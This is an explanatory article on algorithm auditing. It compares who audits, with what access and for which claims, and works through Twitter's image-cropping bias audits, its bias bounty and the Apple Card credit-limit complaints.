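# Internal, third-party and user-led algorithm audits compared: scope, control and reliability

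## Kinds of algorithm audit and the claims they can support

An algorithm audit tests an automated system's behaviour, or how an organisation governs that system, against a stated expectation. The system might rank search results, score job applicants, crop photographs or answer questions about the law. The expectation can come from a statute, a technical standard, the company's advertising or what users think is fair. The testers may be the company that built the system, paid or unpaid outsiders, or ordinary users who notice something odd and start experimenting.

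The University of Michigan's ESC Center commissioned *Auditing AI* (MIT Press, 2026), an introduction to the subject by eleven authors writing as the Marquand House Collective. Their fields include computer science, law, public policy and journalism, according to the centre's *Auditing AI Book Released*. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, quotes their definition of an audit as a "rigorous and systematic evaluation of the core claims, expectations, or standards" that attach to an AI system. The definition does not specify who does the auditing, but the evaluation must be systematic. A few hundred people trying variations on the same photograph might therefore qualify, but one angry post about a bad result would not.

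Other authors make independence part of the definition. NTIA's *Glossary of Terms* (2024), from the US government's telecommunications agency, accepts that a company can audit its own product, but reserves the word "audit" for independent evaluations to distinguish them from others. The worry is conflict of interest. Diakopoulos considers a product team's check of its own product closer to "evaluation" or "assurance", and thinks the worth of an internal audit depends on how much power and independence the internal unit has. The worry is fair, but independence doesn't guarantee quality, and a definition that excludes internal tests makes them harder to compare with other tests. The wider definition includes them and treats independence as one of the things to check.

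Definitions of an audit also disagree about access. Danaé Metaxa, one of the book's authors, describes audits in Penn Engineering's *Opening AI's Black Box* (2026) as a way to learn how a system works without seeing its internals. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define an audit of the most advanced AI developers as one that includes deep access to non-public information. Taken strictly, each definition would exclude most of what the other covers. Metaxa is describing what outsiders can usually do, and hopes that regulators will one day make companies disclose more.

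### From housing tests to online platforms

Audits were used to detect discrimination before they were applied to algorithms. Head and Metaxa, in *AI Auditing*, a set of university lecture slides, begin with activists in the 1940s who visited housing providers to see whether they treated people of colour equally. Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014), in *Auditing Algorithms*, credit economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development in the 1970s. In both accounts, the method is to send in applicants who differ only in race and compare the answers they get.

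Any two live testers differ in more than race, and a tester who expects discrimination may subtly provoke it. Researchers therefore moved to correspondence studies, which send documents instead of people. In the best-known one, which Head and Metaxa summarise, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered about 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with résumés that carried either white-sounding or Black-sounding names. Résumés with white-sounding names were 50% more likely to get a callback.

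Sandvig and colleagues proposed applying this method to internet platforms and recognized that doing so would change it. A housing audit estimated how common discrimination was among many landlords, none of whom mattered much individually. An algorithm audit usually has one target, because a single search engine may hold nearly the whole market in a country. The target has lawyers and a reputation to protect, so the auditor should expect it to resist the audit.

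An early example is SABRE, the flight reservation system that American Airlines launched in 1960 and that travel agents later used to book many airlines. Agents and competitors noticed that American's flights tended to appear first on the screen even when they were longer and more expensive. The rival airlines, which were outsiders but had a stake in the findings, compiled data on the pattern. In the Penn Engineering interview, Metaxa counts their work among the earliest known audits of this kind.

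The 2014 paper sorts algorithm audits into five designs:

- Code audit: researchers obtain the algorithm and read it.
- Noninvasive user audit: researchers ask users about their normal activity on a platform, or collect records of it.
- Scraping audit: a script sends repeated queries to the platform and saves what comes back.
- Sock puppet audit: programs pose as users through simulated accounts, which are fake profiles that a researcher runs to see what the platform shows them.
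- Crowdsourced audit: researchers recruit real people, usually for pay, to act as the testers.

Sandvig and colleagues thought that reading the code would often be less useful than it sounds, because harm tends to come from the algorithm and its data together rather than from a line telling the system to discriminate. When the discussion site Reddit published part of its ranking code, expert programmers argued in public about what the code did. Surveys and scraping make it hard to say what caused a pattern, because the researcher changes nothing and assigns nothing at random. Simulated accounts solve that problem, but they feed false data to the platform and, in the United States in 2014, possibly broke computer-crime law. Sandvig and colleagues preferred crowdsourcing largely because a person paid to make the same clicks probably broke no law.

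The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Technical methods for regulatory inspection of algorithmic systems* (2021) adapted the list for regulators and added a sixth design, in which the auditor queries a programming interface that the platform provides. It also cautions that a simulated account can at best approximate a real person's experience.

### Who audits, and who leads

*Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), a survey of the auditing field, sorts audits into three categories by the auditor's relation to the company. In an internal, or first-party, audit, the organisation that builds or runs the system audits it. In a commissioned, or second-party, audit, that organisation hires an outside firm or team. In a third-party audit, the auditors are outsiders with no contract with the organisation, such as academics, journalists or a regulator.

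Commissioned audits, which the company pays for, may be labelled either "external" or "third-party", and writers use both terms inconsistently. In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) call an auditor "external" only if the company has hired it, whereas Diakopoulos uses the word for anyone outside the company. Brundage and colleagues refer to third-party auditors even where the company may be paying them. *Who Audits the Auditors?* describes the audits under New York City's 2021 law on hiring software as third-party, while Cen and Alur list them as external, meaning that the company hires the auditor.

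The contract affects what the public gets to see. Internal auditors tend to have plenty of access and direct contact with the people who can fix a problem. They can also test before release, which outsiders can do only by invitation or by law. But companies do not usually publish internal results, and outsiders rarely learn whether anyone acted on them.

Audits also differ in who leads them. In a user-led audit, the people who use the system choose what to test and interpret the results. Shen, DeVos and colleagues (2021) named this practice in *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* and described how it proceeds from someone first noticing a problem to, sometimes, a remedy. In a user-assisted audit, experts design the test and users supply data or reports. One team that Shen and colleagues mention used a survey and a browser extension to collect people's Google results and look for partisan bias. The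 researchers set the question and needed users' real accounts to study it.

Li, Kingsley and colleagues (2023), in *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits*, point out that the two dimensions can combine in different ways. Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing the Regulatory Gap*, simply count users and affected communities as third parties. Most user-led audits fit that category, but they can also fall outside it.

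| | Experts lead | Users lead |
|---|---|---|
| Internal (first-party) | A company team tests its own system | Employees use the system and probe whatever strikes them |
| Commissioned (second-party) | A contractor examines the system for a fee | A company recruits users and lets them decide what to test |
| Third-party | Academics, journalists or regulators run the test | Users start testing on their own and compare results |

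For the middle cell on the right, Li and colleagues give the example of a company that hires a crowd of workers to test a system methodically. If the company hands out the tasks, though, the workers are only assisting. Shen and colleagues distinguish hired crowds, who work through small tasks set by others, often without knowing where the audit is heading, from users in an everyday audit, who decide for themselves how to proceed. A company that advertises user testing may therefore have kept full control of the audit question.

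### Levels of access

Black-box access lets an auditor only submit inputs and see outputs, as anyone with a chatbot account can. White-box access lets an auditor inspect the system's code, parameters or internal computations. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) also describes intermediate access, in which the auditor sees some internal information, such as the probabilities a language model assigns to its possible next words. With full white-box access, an auditor can also retrain the model slightly to check whether it has a harmful ability that it does not normally show.

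They add a category called outside-the-box access, which covers everything around the system: documents, training data, deployment details and the results of the company's own tests. They also put source code here, while Diakopoulos treats it as white-box. An auditor could have every parameter of a model and still not know what data it was trained on or what the company's staff had found in testing. Documents and data let an auditor trace a fault to a decision somebody made.

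Cen and Alur treat black-box access as the minimum for a meaningful audit, partly because it lets auditors firmly attribute what they observe to the system itself. Users often have less access. A person scrolling a video feed sees the outputs but controls few of the inputs, and cannot rerun yesterday's feed with one detail changed. An auditor's relation to the company does not fully determine its access, since a regulator with legal powers may read internal files that a hired contractor never sees.

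### Five kinds of claim

Audits that seem to contradict each other often support different kinds of claim. An existence claim states that a system has produced a given failure at least once. One case is enough to support it if the auditor can show the input and the output and rule out a fake. Shen and colleagues recount how a product team spent months removing gender and racial bias from an image-captioning system, then learned after release that it was labelling mosques and synagogues as churches. A handful of examples can establish that this failure happens, but not how often.

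A rate claim states that a failure occurs in a given share of cases, so the auditor must know how many cases could have failed. Metaxa's group collected thousands of chatbot answers to questions about US abortion law and checked them against the law in each state. According to the Penn Engineering interview, about 78% were accurate on average. The group could calculate this rate because it knew how many answers it had collected, but the rate is for the group's own questions. People who word theirs differently might get more or less accurate answers.

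The same study supports a disparity claim, meaning a claim that outcomes differ between groups. Accuracy ranged from 44% for North Dakota to 99% for Vermont, and was generally lower in states with more restrictions. A disparity claim needs a rate for each group, measured in the same way, with enough cases in each. A survey that includes few people from the affected group may miss the difference. Measuring a gap also doesn't establish its cause. The chatbots might do worse on North Dakota because its rules are more complicated, because those rules changed after the training data ended, or for some other reason.

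To explain an outcome, an auditor has to make a causal claim that a particular feature or decision produces it. The cleanest evidence comes from changing one thing at random and keeping the rest the same. The résumé study did this with names, and auditors can do it with the stated age or gender of simulated accounts. Such an experiment shows that the name changed the response, but not what the employer was thinking. Likewise, Cen and Alur concede that black-box audits cannot establish what a system's developers intended. When the cause is a design choice, the auditor needs other data. Head and Metaxa describe a 2019 study of an algorithm that gave US patients risk scores. Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. The researchers, who had health data, found that this happened because the algorithm used the cost of a patient's care as a stand-in for the patient's needs.

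A compliance claim states that a system meets a standard, or that a failure is absent or rare enough. It requires a written standard and evidence on every part of it. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2025) observes that tests against defined standards can be very effective in getting people to act. But a standard covers only the harms that somebody thought to write down. For the captioning team, a standard on gender and race would not have covered synagogues.

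Compliance claims also become outdated as companies change their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues warn that a sound conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. The harder problem is proving that a failure is absent, because no number of clean results can rule out a failure that a single case would confirm.

### A failure that occurs once in 10,000 uses

Suppose a system fails at random once in every 10,000 uses, and its maker tests it on 300 items before release. Each item has a 0.9999 chance of passing, so the chance that all 300 pass is 0.9999^300, or about 0.97. The test therefore has only about a 3% chance of revealing the failure, and if it doesn't, the maker can truthfully say that it tested the system and found nothing.

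The system then goes on the market and people use it a million times, which produces 100 failures on average. If one affected user in 20 posts about the failure, five reports appear. These reports are good evidence that the failure exists, and the internal test, though properly run, was very unlikely to find it.

An outsider who sees only the five reports cannot work out the failure rate. The expected number of reports is the number of uses, times the failure rate, times the share of affected users who post. Even with the million uses known, five reports would fit a system that fails once in 1,000 uses if only one affected user in 200 posts, or one that fails once in 100,000 uses if half of those affected post. Counting posts more carefully does not help much, because not every post documents a new failure. Li and colleagues studied nearly 18,000 tweets from four user-led audits and found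 that some offered evidence, while others passed on someone else's finding or vented about it. Comparisons between groups have a similar problem, since one group may post more than another.

The company is only somewhat better placed. Its logs record the million uses, but they don't mark the 100 that went wrong unless someone has anticipated that kind of failure and built a way to detect it.

If the 300 trials were random, their clean results put the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at about 1%. By what statisticians call the rule of three, the bound is about 3/n when n random trials produce no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n random trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting that equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3 and, for small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is very nearly −p. If the true rate were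 higher than this bound, n random trials would produce no failures less than one time in 20.

A test of 300 trials without a failure supports the claim that the system fails in less than about 1% of uses, which would still allow 10,000 failures in a million uses. To support a claim of fewer than 1 failure in 10,000 uses, the company would need about 30,000 trials without a failure.

The burden of proof determines whether anyone has to run those 30,000 trials. Cen and Alur treat an audit as a statistical hypothesis test, in which the starting assumption serves as a legal presumption. If the rules presume that a system complies until an auditor shows otherwise, it can stay on the market after 300 clean results. If the company must show that failures are rarer than 1 in 10,000, 300 clean results are far too few. A strict burden can also count against systems that meet the standard. A system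 that fails only once in 100,000 uses, ten times better than the standard, would still have about a one in four chance of failing at least once in 30,000 trials.

All of this holds only for the population that the tester sampled, and real failures are seldom spread evenly. If a system fails on one in ten photographs of a certain kind, and that kind makes up one in 1,000 of the photographs people upload, the overall rate is still 1 in 10,000. A test set that contains none of these photographs will not reveal the failure, even if it has a million items. Someone who knows to test that kind, perhaps because the photographs are of their own family, has about a 96% chance of finding the failure in 30 tries. Those tries give a rate only for that kind of photograph. Converting it to a rate for the whole system requires knowing how common such photographs are, and the company usually holds that number.

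## Twitter's image cropping: one system tested by users, the company and outside researchers

From 2018 to 2021, Twitter (now X) used a machine-learning model to choose which part of a photograph to show in a tweet's preview. Users tested the model publicly in September 2020, and Twitter's own researchers tested it over the following months. An outside team then ran a third set of tests. All three sets covered race and gender, and their results differed considerably on some questions.

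### How the cropper worked

Image previews have a fixed shape, so photographs often have to be cropped to fit. Twitter used face detection to choose the crop until 2018, when it switched to saliency, an estimate of how likely people are to look at each region of an image. The company trained a model on eye-tracking data to predict where people would look in new images. Faces tend to score high, as do text, objects and areas of strong contrast.

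*Image Cropping on Twitter* (Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra, 2021) describes how the system crops an image. The software lays a grid of points over the image, and the model gives each point a saliency score. The cropping code then trims either the width or the height, keeping the single highest-scoring point inside the frame. It repeats this for each preview shape that devices need. If the scores on the left and right halves nearly mirror each other, it crops to the centre instead.

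When a photograph shows two people standing far apart, the preview therefore includes the person whose face scores higher and drops the other, even if the scores differ very slightly. The same person is dropped every time anyone posts that picture. Yee and colleagues call this "argmax bias", after the mathematical term for picking whatever scores highest. They think the problem extends to any model that always returns its top answer when several answers are nearly tied.

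Twitter tested the cropper before launch, but the company admitted in *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020) that it should have published its method at the same time. Texas Public Radio (2020) reported that Twitter first replied to the complaints by saying that its testing had found no evidence of racial or gender bias, although it had "more analysis to do". Users couldn't weigh that answer because they didn't know how many pictures the company had tried or how large a bias the test could have missed.

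### What users did in September 2020

On 18 September 2020 Colin Madland, a PhD student, tweeted that Zoom's software had failed to recognise a Black colleague's face and had erased him from a video call. Madland posted a wide screenshot of them side by side. Twitter's preview showed only Madland, who has lighter skin. He flipped the image to swap their positions and reposted it, and the preview still showed Madland.

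Shen and colleagues use this case, among others, to divide user-led audits into four phases. The first is initiation, in which someone using a product normally notices behaviour that looks harmful. Madland's post was the initiation in this case. Shen and colleagues suggest he may have noticed the behaviour more readily because he was already writing about a racial failure in other software. The second phase is awareness raising, in which people share the finding. Li and colleagues found that tweets about the cropper peaked three days after the first post, at 3,378 in a day.

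The third phase is hypothesising and testing. The best-known test used a very tall image with Barack Obama's face at one end and Senator Mitch McConnell's at the other, separated by enough blank space that no preview could hold both. The preview showed McConnell whichever end he was at. Somebody suggested that the cropper was selecting for red, because McConnell wore a red tie and Obama a blue one. The tester swapped the ties, and the preview still showed McConnell. Other users varied the background, the contrast and the number of people, and some tried cartoon characters and dogs. One of Twitter's engineering leads said in the discussion that the cropper did not use facial recognition.

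The fourth phase is remediation, which can mean publicity, legal action or a change to the product. In Twitter's case, it began within two weeks. The company apologised, and on 1 October it promised to rely less on the model and to show people the crop before they posted. Many audits never reach this phase, and Shen and colleagues stress that the phases can overlap or come in a different order.

The Obama–McConnell test was a better experiment than it might look. Flipping the image ruled out position as the explanation for this pair of photographs, and swapping the ties ruled out the ties. But the two men differ in age, expression and lighting as well as in skin colour. Li and colleagues quote a user who proposed darkening McConnell's face and lightening Obama's, which would have come closer to isolating skin tone. Reposting the same image added no evidence, because the cropper gives the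 same picture the same crop each time.

The posts showed that the cropper had, at least once, cut a Black man from the preview and kept a white one. Whether one case is enough to justify a remedy depends on the complaint. Shen and colleagues distinguish "instance-based" auditing, where one case is enough, from "comparison-based" auditing, where the auditor has to show a pattern. When Google Photos labelled a picture of Black people as gorillas, nobody needed to check how often it did the same to white people. Cropping requires a comparison because the preview has to leave someone out when two people can't both fit. One crop shows little until somebody counts how often each group is left out.

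### How many of the tweets tested anything

Li and colleagues collected 11,323 tweets about Twitter's image cropper, from 10,160 people, and sorted them by their role in the audit. Only about 9.7%, or roughly 1,100 tweets, offered evidence for or against a hypothesis. Another 5.7% proposed an explanation or a new test. The largest group, 69%, mainly expressed a reaction such as anger or disbelief. Most of the rest passed on news or put the problem in a wider context.

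These shares are approximate. The researchers hand-labelled 1,800 tweets from this audit and three others, then used them to train a classifier that labelled the rest with about 88% accuracy. Each tweet got at most one label, so an angry tweet with a test image attached counted as either evidence or reaction. Still, the shares suggest a small group of testers and a large audience. Only about 6% of participants tweeted more than once, and seven of the ten most prolific had a research or technical background.

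Li and colleagues argue that short, emotional tweets were a large part of what made Twitter respond. An earlier complaint about the same cropper suggests that without such tweets, the issue fades. In January 2019 the technology site VentureBeat tweeted an article with a picture of four AI specialists, two women and two men. The preview kept the men's heads but cut off both women's, leaving the women's chests in view. A user pointed this out and a handful of people replied, some to argue over whether Twitter or VentureBeat was to blame, but the complaint went no further.

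Shen and colleagues can't fully explain the difference. The people who started the two audits had followings of similar size. The racial test was easy to copy and vary, which may have helped it spread, and by 2020 the Black Lives Matter movement had made many people more alert to racial injustice. But people were interested in gender too, as a thread on the subject in November 2020 drew almost four times the engagement of the earlier ones. The attention a complaint got was a poor guide to how serious the fault was, since the outside audit later found that crops like the 2019 one were common in a certain kind of photograph.

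At least one user, the machine-learning researcher Vinay Prabhu, tried to count how often the cropper favoured each group. Prabhu, who later worked on the outside audit, ran 92 trials that each paired a lighter-skinned and a darker-skinned person, using portraits from the Chicago Face Database, a standardised set of research photographs. The cropper favoured the Black faces, the opposite of what the viral posts had suggested. Yee and colleagues point out that the portraits had a plain white background, against which darker skin stands out more.

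Prabhu's 92 trials were also too few to rule out a modest bias in either direction. If the cropper had no preference, chance alone would produce splits at least as uneven as 60 to 40 about one time in 20. The experiment was still a useful warning against generalising from the Obama–McConnell images.

### Twitter's internal audit

Yee and colleagues, all Twitter employees, took their questions from the users. They asked whether the cropper favoured one race or gender, whether it focused on women's bodies, and whether a company should be making this decision for people at all. For the first question they used a standard called demographic parity. When the cropper has to choose between two people, it should choose each group about equally often. The cropper fails the standard for group a compared with group b if

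P(R = 1 | A = a) / P(R = 1 | A = b) ≤ 1 − ε

Here A is the person's group, and R = 1 means that the highest-scoring point falls on that person. When someone from group a is paired with someone from group b, the top of the fraction is the probability that this point falls on the person from group a, and the bottom is the probability that it falls on the person from group b. The symbol ε is the amount of inequality the auditor will tolerate, so if ε is zero, any shortfall counts.

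They used Wikidata, the database linked to Wikipedia, to collect 4,073 photographs of celebrities with recorded gender and ethnicity. They mapped ethnicity onto the racial categories of the US census and dropped groups with too few pictures. That left 621 Black women, 1,348 Black men, 213 white women and 606 white men, giving six possible pairings of groups. They ran 10,000 trials for each pairing. In each trial, they drew one picture at random from each group, joined the two side by side, ran the model and noted which picture contained the highest-scoring point.

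Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021) summarised the results as differences from parity. A "4% difference" sounds as if white people won 4% more often than Black people, but it means four percentage points away from an even split, or 54 wins to 46. In that form, the published results were:

- Women against men: 58 to 42 in favour of women.
- White people against Black people: 54 to 46 in favour of white people.
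- White women against Black women: 57 to 43 in favour of white women.
- White men against Black men: 52 to 48 in favour of white men.

The gap between white women and Black men was wider, at 63.5 to 36.5.

Whether these are violations depends on the tolerance ε, for which the paper gives no value. If an auditor sets it at 0.2, the group chosen less often must still be chosen at least about 80% as often as the other. The overall race result then passes (46/54 = 0.85), but the gender result fails (42/58 = 0.72), as does the race result among women alone (0.75). Yee and colleagues used a statistical test instead of a tolerance. With 10,000 draws the margin of error is about one percentage point, so they treated anything beyond 51 to 49 as a real preference within their dataset.

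The words "within their dataset" matter because the margin of error covers only the random variation from drawing pairs. It doesn't cover the choice of photographs, however many pairs are drawn. The 10,000 pairings of white women with Black women all reuse the same 213 pictures of white women, and a different 213 might have given a noticeably different result.

A smaller test could have missed the bias. If the true split is 54 to 46, a test with 92 pairs has only about a one in eight chance of telling it apart from an even split. An auditor would need around 1,200 pairs to have an 80% chance. Twitter could have run an honest but small test before launch and found nothing. The bias was also much milder than most people would have guessed from the viral posts. Users who tried random pairs of celebrities would have seen the crop favor the Black face nearly half the time, and probably wouldn't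 have posted those results.

### The race result changed when the pictures were apart

Yee and colleagues then varied the method. Scaling all the pictures to the same height made no significant difference, but scoring each picture separately and then comparing the two pictures' highest scores changed the results substantially. The algorithm still favored women over men, but its preference for white faces shrank among women and became a preference for Black faces among men.

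The racial gap therefore depended on what else was in the image, not only on the model giving white faces higher scores. The researchers tentatively attribute the gap to contrast. Most of the celebrity photographs had dark backgrounds, so joining two of them put lighter skin against a larger dark area. Prabhu's white backgrounds would have had the reverse effect, which fits his result. Contrast between dark eyes and light skin may have added to the gap, and the higher peak scores in women's pictures might have a similar cause, perhaps make-up.

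Yee and colleagues call these explanations speculative and say that a technical cause would not excuse the outcome. They also did not check whether the eye-tracking data was itself biased. The audit therefore supports the claim that there was a disparity for these photographs, but its explanation of the cause is only tentative.

The tests also differed from everyday use. Almost everyone who examined race, on Twitter or inside the company, used collages of two separate portraits. In a snapshot of friends at a party, people share the lighting and background and usually stand close together. Since merely joining two pictures could change the racial result, tests on collages may not be good evidence of how the system treated snapshots. Twitter was in the best position to sample real uploads showing two people, but its audit used public photographs of celebrities. The advantage was that outsiders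 could rebuild the dataset and, with the code Twitter released, rerun the whole analysis.

### Crops centred on women's bodies

Users had also complained that the cropper cut off women's heads and showed their chests or legs. Some called this an algorithmic "male gaze", a term from film theory for showing women as objects for heterosexual men to look at. The fear was that the model had learned this way of looking at women from the people whose eye movements were used to train it.

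Yee and colleagues randomly chose 100 pictures of men and 100 of women from the celebrity set, using only tall pictures with more than one high-scoring region. The model cropped away from the head in at most three pictures per group. In those, it had given its highest score to a detail such as a jersey number or a badge, and the pattern was the same for men and women. A smaller check, with ten pictures per gender that showed more skin, gave similar results. They concluded that the model probably had no built-in male gaze, but noted that a larger study could measure the effect properly.

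*Auditing saliency cropping algorithms*, a 2022 paper by Prabhu, Whaley and Birhane, reported a very different rate. In 138 of 336 photographs of women, or 41%, Twitter's cropper centred the crop on the woman's body (95% interval 36% to 46%). The team had gathered examples of the offending crops from Twitter and noticed that all were tall, full-length photographs from red-carpet events, taken in front of backdrops covered in logos. They traced these to Walt Disney Television's Flickr account and picked the 336 photographs, all of the same type, from seven event albums there. They then ran the cropper on each one and judged the crops by eye.

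Chance can't explain the gap between the two results, because three bad crops in 100 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 8.5%, far below 36%. Yet the two teams largely agree about the cause. Prabhu and colleagues found from the saliency maps that in the bad crops the highest-scoring point lay on a logo behind the woman or on something she was wearing. In some other pictures it also lay on a logo, but the logo was near her head, so the crop was fine. The model must therefore have missed the face in more photographs than the 138 it cropped badly.

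The rates differ because the teams sampled different kinds of photographs. Twitter's researchers drew from celebrity portraits in general, where a prominent logo is unusual, while the outside team deliberately collected photographs full of logos. Each rate is fair for its own kind of picture, but Twitter's would have badly misled a woman about to post her photograph from an awards ceremony, and the outside team's 41% would be just as misleading if applied to all pictures of women. Neither team measured how common logo backdrops were among the photographs people uploaded, so no one can calculate an overall rate from the two figures.

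Even for red-carpet pictures, the 41% rate is less certain than its interval suggests. The rate was 19% in the album from the 2016 Emmys, a television awards show, and 79% in the album from that year's ESPYs, a sports awards show. Pictures in an album share a backdrop, so the height of its logos can cause many pictures to fail together. The interval treats all 336 pictures as independent, so the rate for an eighth event could easily have fallen well outside it.

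The outside result does not show that women fared worse than men, because the albums contained only pictures of women. The tool might have cropped out men's heads just as often against the same backdrop. Twitter's small test did include men and found no difference. Yee and colleagues doubt that equal rates would make the crops harmless, because someone scrolling past a headless picture of a woman does not know that a jersey number or a saliency score explains the crop.

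To investigate the cause further, the outside team ran the same 336 photographs through two other cropping tools. Google's cut into the face in only three photographs, and Apple's in none, even when the team applied Twitter's cropping rule to Apple's scores. The bad crops evidently came from the combination of a logo backdrop and Twitter's model, which gave logos more weight relative to faces than the other two did. Prabhu and colleagues warn against concluding that Google's and Apple's tools are better in general, because the team tested only one type of picture and one preview shape.

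### Race and gender in the outside audit

In the same paper, the team returned to the question Madland had raised. They copied the layout of the Obama–McConnell image, with one face at the top, one at the bottom and a white block between them. They used neutral portraits from the Chicago Face Database, whose volunteers stated their own race and gender and posed the same way under the same lighting. These portraits are more comparable than celebrity photographs. The team made 500 images for each of the six pairings and recorded which face remained after cropping.

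| Pairing (500 images each) | Twitter | Google | Apple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black man / white man | 206 / 294 | 265 / 128 | 363 / 137 |
| Black woman / white woman | 91 / 409 | 209 / 180 | 396 / 104 |
| Black man / white woman | 52 / 448 | 299 / 99 | 389 / 111 |
| Black woman / white man | 256 / 244 | 196 / 193 | 385 / 115 |
| Black man / Black woman | 231 / 269 | 294 / 120 | 161 / 339 |
| White man / white woman | 149 / 351 | 287 / 119 | 317 / 183 |

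Google's figures don't add up to 500 because its tool cropped about a fifth of the images to the blank middle, cutting out both faces.

The internal and outside audits of Twitter's cropper mostly found that it favored the same groups, but by very different margins. It favored white women over Black women 57 to 43 in the internal audit and 82 to 18 in the outside one. It chose white women over Black men 63.5% of the time in the internal audit and 90% in the outside one. The other companies' tools often favored the opposite group. Apple's favored the Black face in every cross-race pairing, usually by a wide margin, and both companies' tools favored white men over white women.

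The original Obama–McConnell picture also gave three different results. Google's tool would have shown Obama. The highest-scoring point in Apple's model would have been McConnell's red tie, so the explanation that the tie drew the crop, which users had rejected for Twitter's cropper, was correct for Apple's model.

These results also count against the contrast explanation, because they show that pale surroundings don't always help darker faces. In Prabhu's 92 trials in 2020, which used faces from the same database, also with white backgrounds, Twitter's cropper favoured Black faces. About a year later, his team put a white block between faces from that database, and the cropper favoured white faces in three of the four cross-race pairings. The earlier experiment was small, so chance may account for some of the conflict, and the details of the layout may account for more. The team found that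 changing the height-to-width ratio, the lighting or the shade of the background could transform the results, and wrote that it was "worryingly easy" to get whatever figures one wanted.

That warning applies to every percentage in this case, including theirs. The tests are good evidence that the cropper treated groups unequally on several sets of pictures, and that white women did best against the other groups in both large sets. They don't give a single number for how biased it was. A company could have produced a respectable score without falsifying anything by reporting only its most flattering layout, and a critic could have produced a poor one by reporting only the least flattering.

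Twitter had published its cropping code along with its audit, so the outside researchers could see the saliency score of every region of an image and trace a bad crop to a logo. Google's tool returned only the crop and two summary scores, so the researchers could count outcomes but had to guess at the reasons for them.

### Why Twitter dropped the cropper

Twitter promised to change its product in October 2020, after the user audit but before anyone had reliable figures. Yee and colleagues did not collect their photographs until that November. In March 2021 the company began testing previews that showed photographs of standard proportions in full, and by May everyone had them. It published the internal audit that same month.

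Twitter's main argument for removing the cropping algorithm was that it takes away people's choice about how to present themselves, which would have remained a problem even with perfect equality between groups. Yee and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a darker-skinned and a lighter-skinned person. Cropping one of them out means something different if the caption is about software engineers than if it is about criminals, and parity scores don't reflect the caption. They also considered milder remedies, such as choosing at random among the high-scoring points or letting users pick from several, but each kept some of the faults or gave users more work.

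Twitter could give up automated cropping easily because showing the whole picture removed the disputed decision for most photographs. Few automated systems have such a simple alternative. A bank, for example, can't stop deciding who gets credit, so the exact size of a disparity in its system would matter much more.

### The bias bounty and its successors

Later in 2021 Twitter offered prizes to outsiders who could find harms that its own audit had missed. This was a bias bounty, named after the bug bounties that software companies pay for reports of security flaws. Kucenko, Dennler and He (2025), in *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties*, describe it as the first. Entrants received the model and the cropping code, and had one week to submit a description of the harm along with code that reproduced it. Five winners shared $7,000, with $3,500 for first place. That August Pradeep (2021), in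 *Twitter's image cropping algorithm favours "slim, beautiful and light-skinned faces"*, reported a preference that went beyond the race and gender categories of the internal audit.

A bounty combines features of several kinds of audit. Outsiders choose what to look for, but the company chooses the system, the deadline and the scoring. Twitter's rules gave more points for harms that affected more people. The Algorithmic Justice League, an American advocacy organisation, objected that this discouraged entrants from looking for harms to small groups, such as trans people. It also pointed out that the users who had reported the problem in 2020 got no reward or recognition. AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that campaigns on automated systems, complained that Twitter had opened up a fairly unimportant algorithm but not the ones that ranked posts and targeted advertising.

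How much users gained from the format is debatable. The organisers said some entrants had no machine-learning expertise. Shen and colleagues think the contest still relied heavily on technical skill, though it drew on what ordinary users had already found. They would rather start with an open phase in which anyone can report a problem, then have specialists follow up. The cropper had already been examined in roughly this order, though nobody had planned it.

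Few organisations copied Twitter's bias bounty. The research firm Forrester had predicted that several major companies would offer them in 2022. Kucenko and colleagues searched for programmes in November 2024 and found five in total, all American. When they published in October 2025, Twitter was still the only company to have run a bias bounty on its own AI tool, and had never held a second. The later programmes came from two non-profits, a security platform that sells the service to clients, and the US Department of Defense. The department offered $24,000 to people who could find bias in a language model. The winner showed, among other things, that the model discriminated against pregnant women and tended to assume that senior officers were men.

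Companies have reasons not to offer bias bounties. A bounty can look like an admission of bias, someone has to check all the reports, and a serious finding might mean rebuilding or withdrawing a profitable product. Twitter faced little of that risk, since users had already exposed the cropper's faults and the company had mostly stopped using it. The later contests have done little to widen participation. Four of the five programmes were open to the public, and some required no coding, but most of the winners that Kucenko and colleagues could identify had quantitative backgrounds, often in AI.

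## Apple Card, Yelp and Booking.com: user complaints checked against fuller evidence

Anyone with a Twitter account could test the image cropper as often as they liked, but users in three other audits had less room to experiment. Couples compared the credit limits on their Apple Cards, business owners saw good reviews disappear from their Yelp pages, and hotel guests noticed that Booking.com had raised the low marks they gave. People with more evidence, or more power to get it, later reviewed all three complaints. A state regulator examined the bank's records, federal judges ruled on the claims against Yelp, and researchers compared hotel scores across websites.

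### The Apple Card complaints

Apple and the bank Goldman Sachs launched the Apple Card credit card in August 2019. Goldman Sachs decided who got one and how much they could borrow. On 7 November the tech entrepreneur David Heinemeier Hansson began tweeting that his credit limit was 20 times his wife's. The couple filed joint tax returns, and Shen and colleagues record that she had the higher credit score. In a tweet quoted by PaymentsJournal, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak replied that he had ten times his wife's limit, although they had no separate accounts or assets. Hansson blamed sex discrimination and complained that nobody in customer service could explain the algorithm.

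Within days the bank looked again at both women's files and raised their limits to match their husbands'. It also dropped a rule that had made new cardholders wait six months before asking for a higher limit.

Li and colleagues count the Apple Card case among their four user-led audits and note that it rested on users' experiences and testimonies. Users had little other evidence, because a woman can't resubmit her own application as a man to see what changes. The closest comparison is between spouses who share a home and savings, but they are less alike as applicants than they appear, because credit agencies keep a file on each person, not each household.

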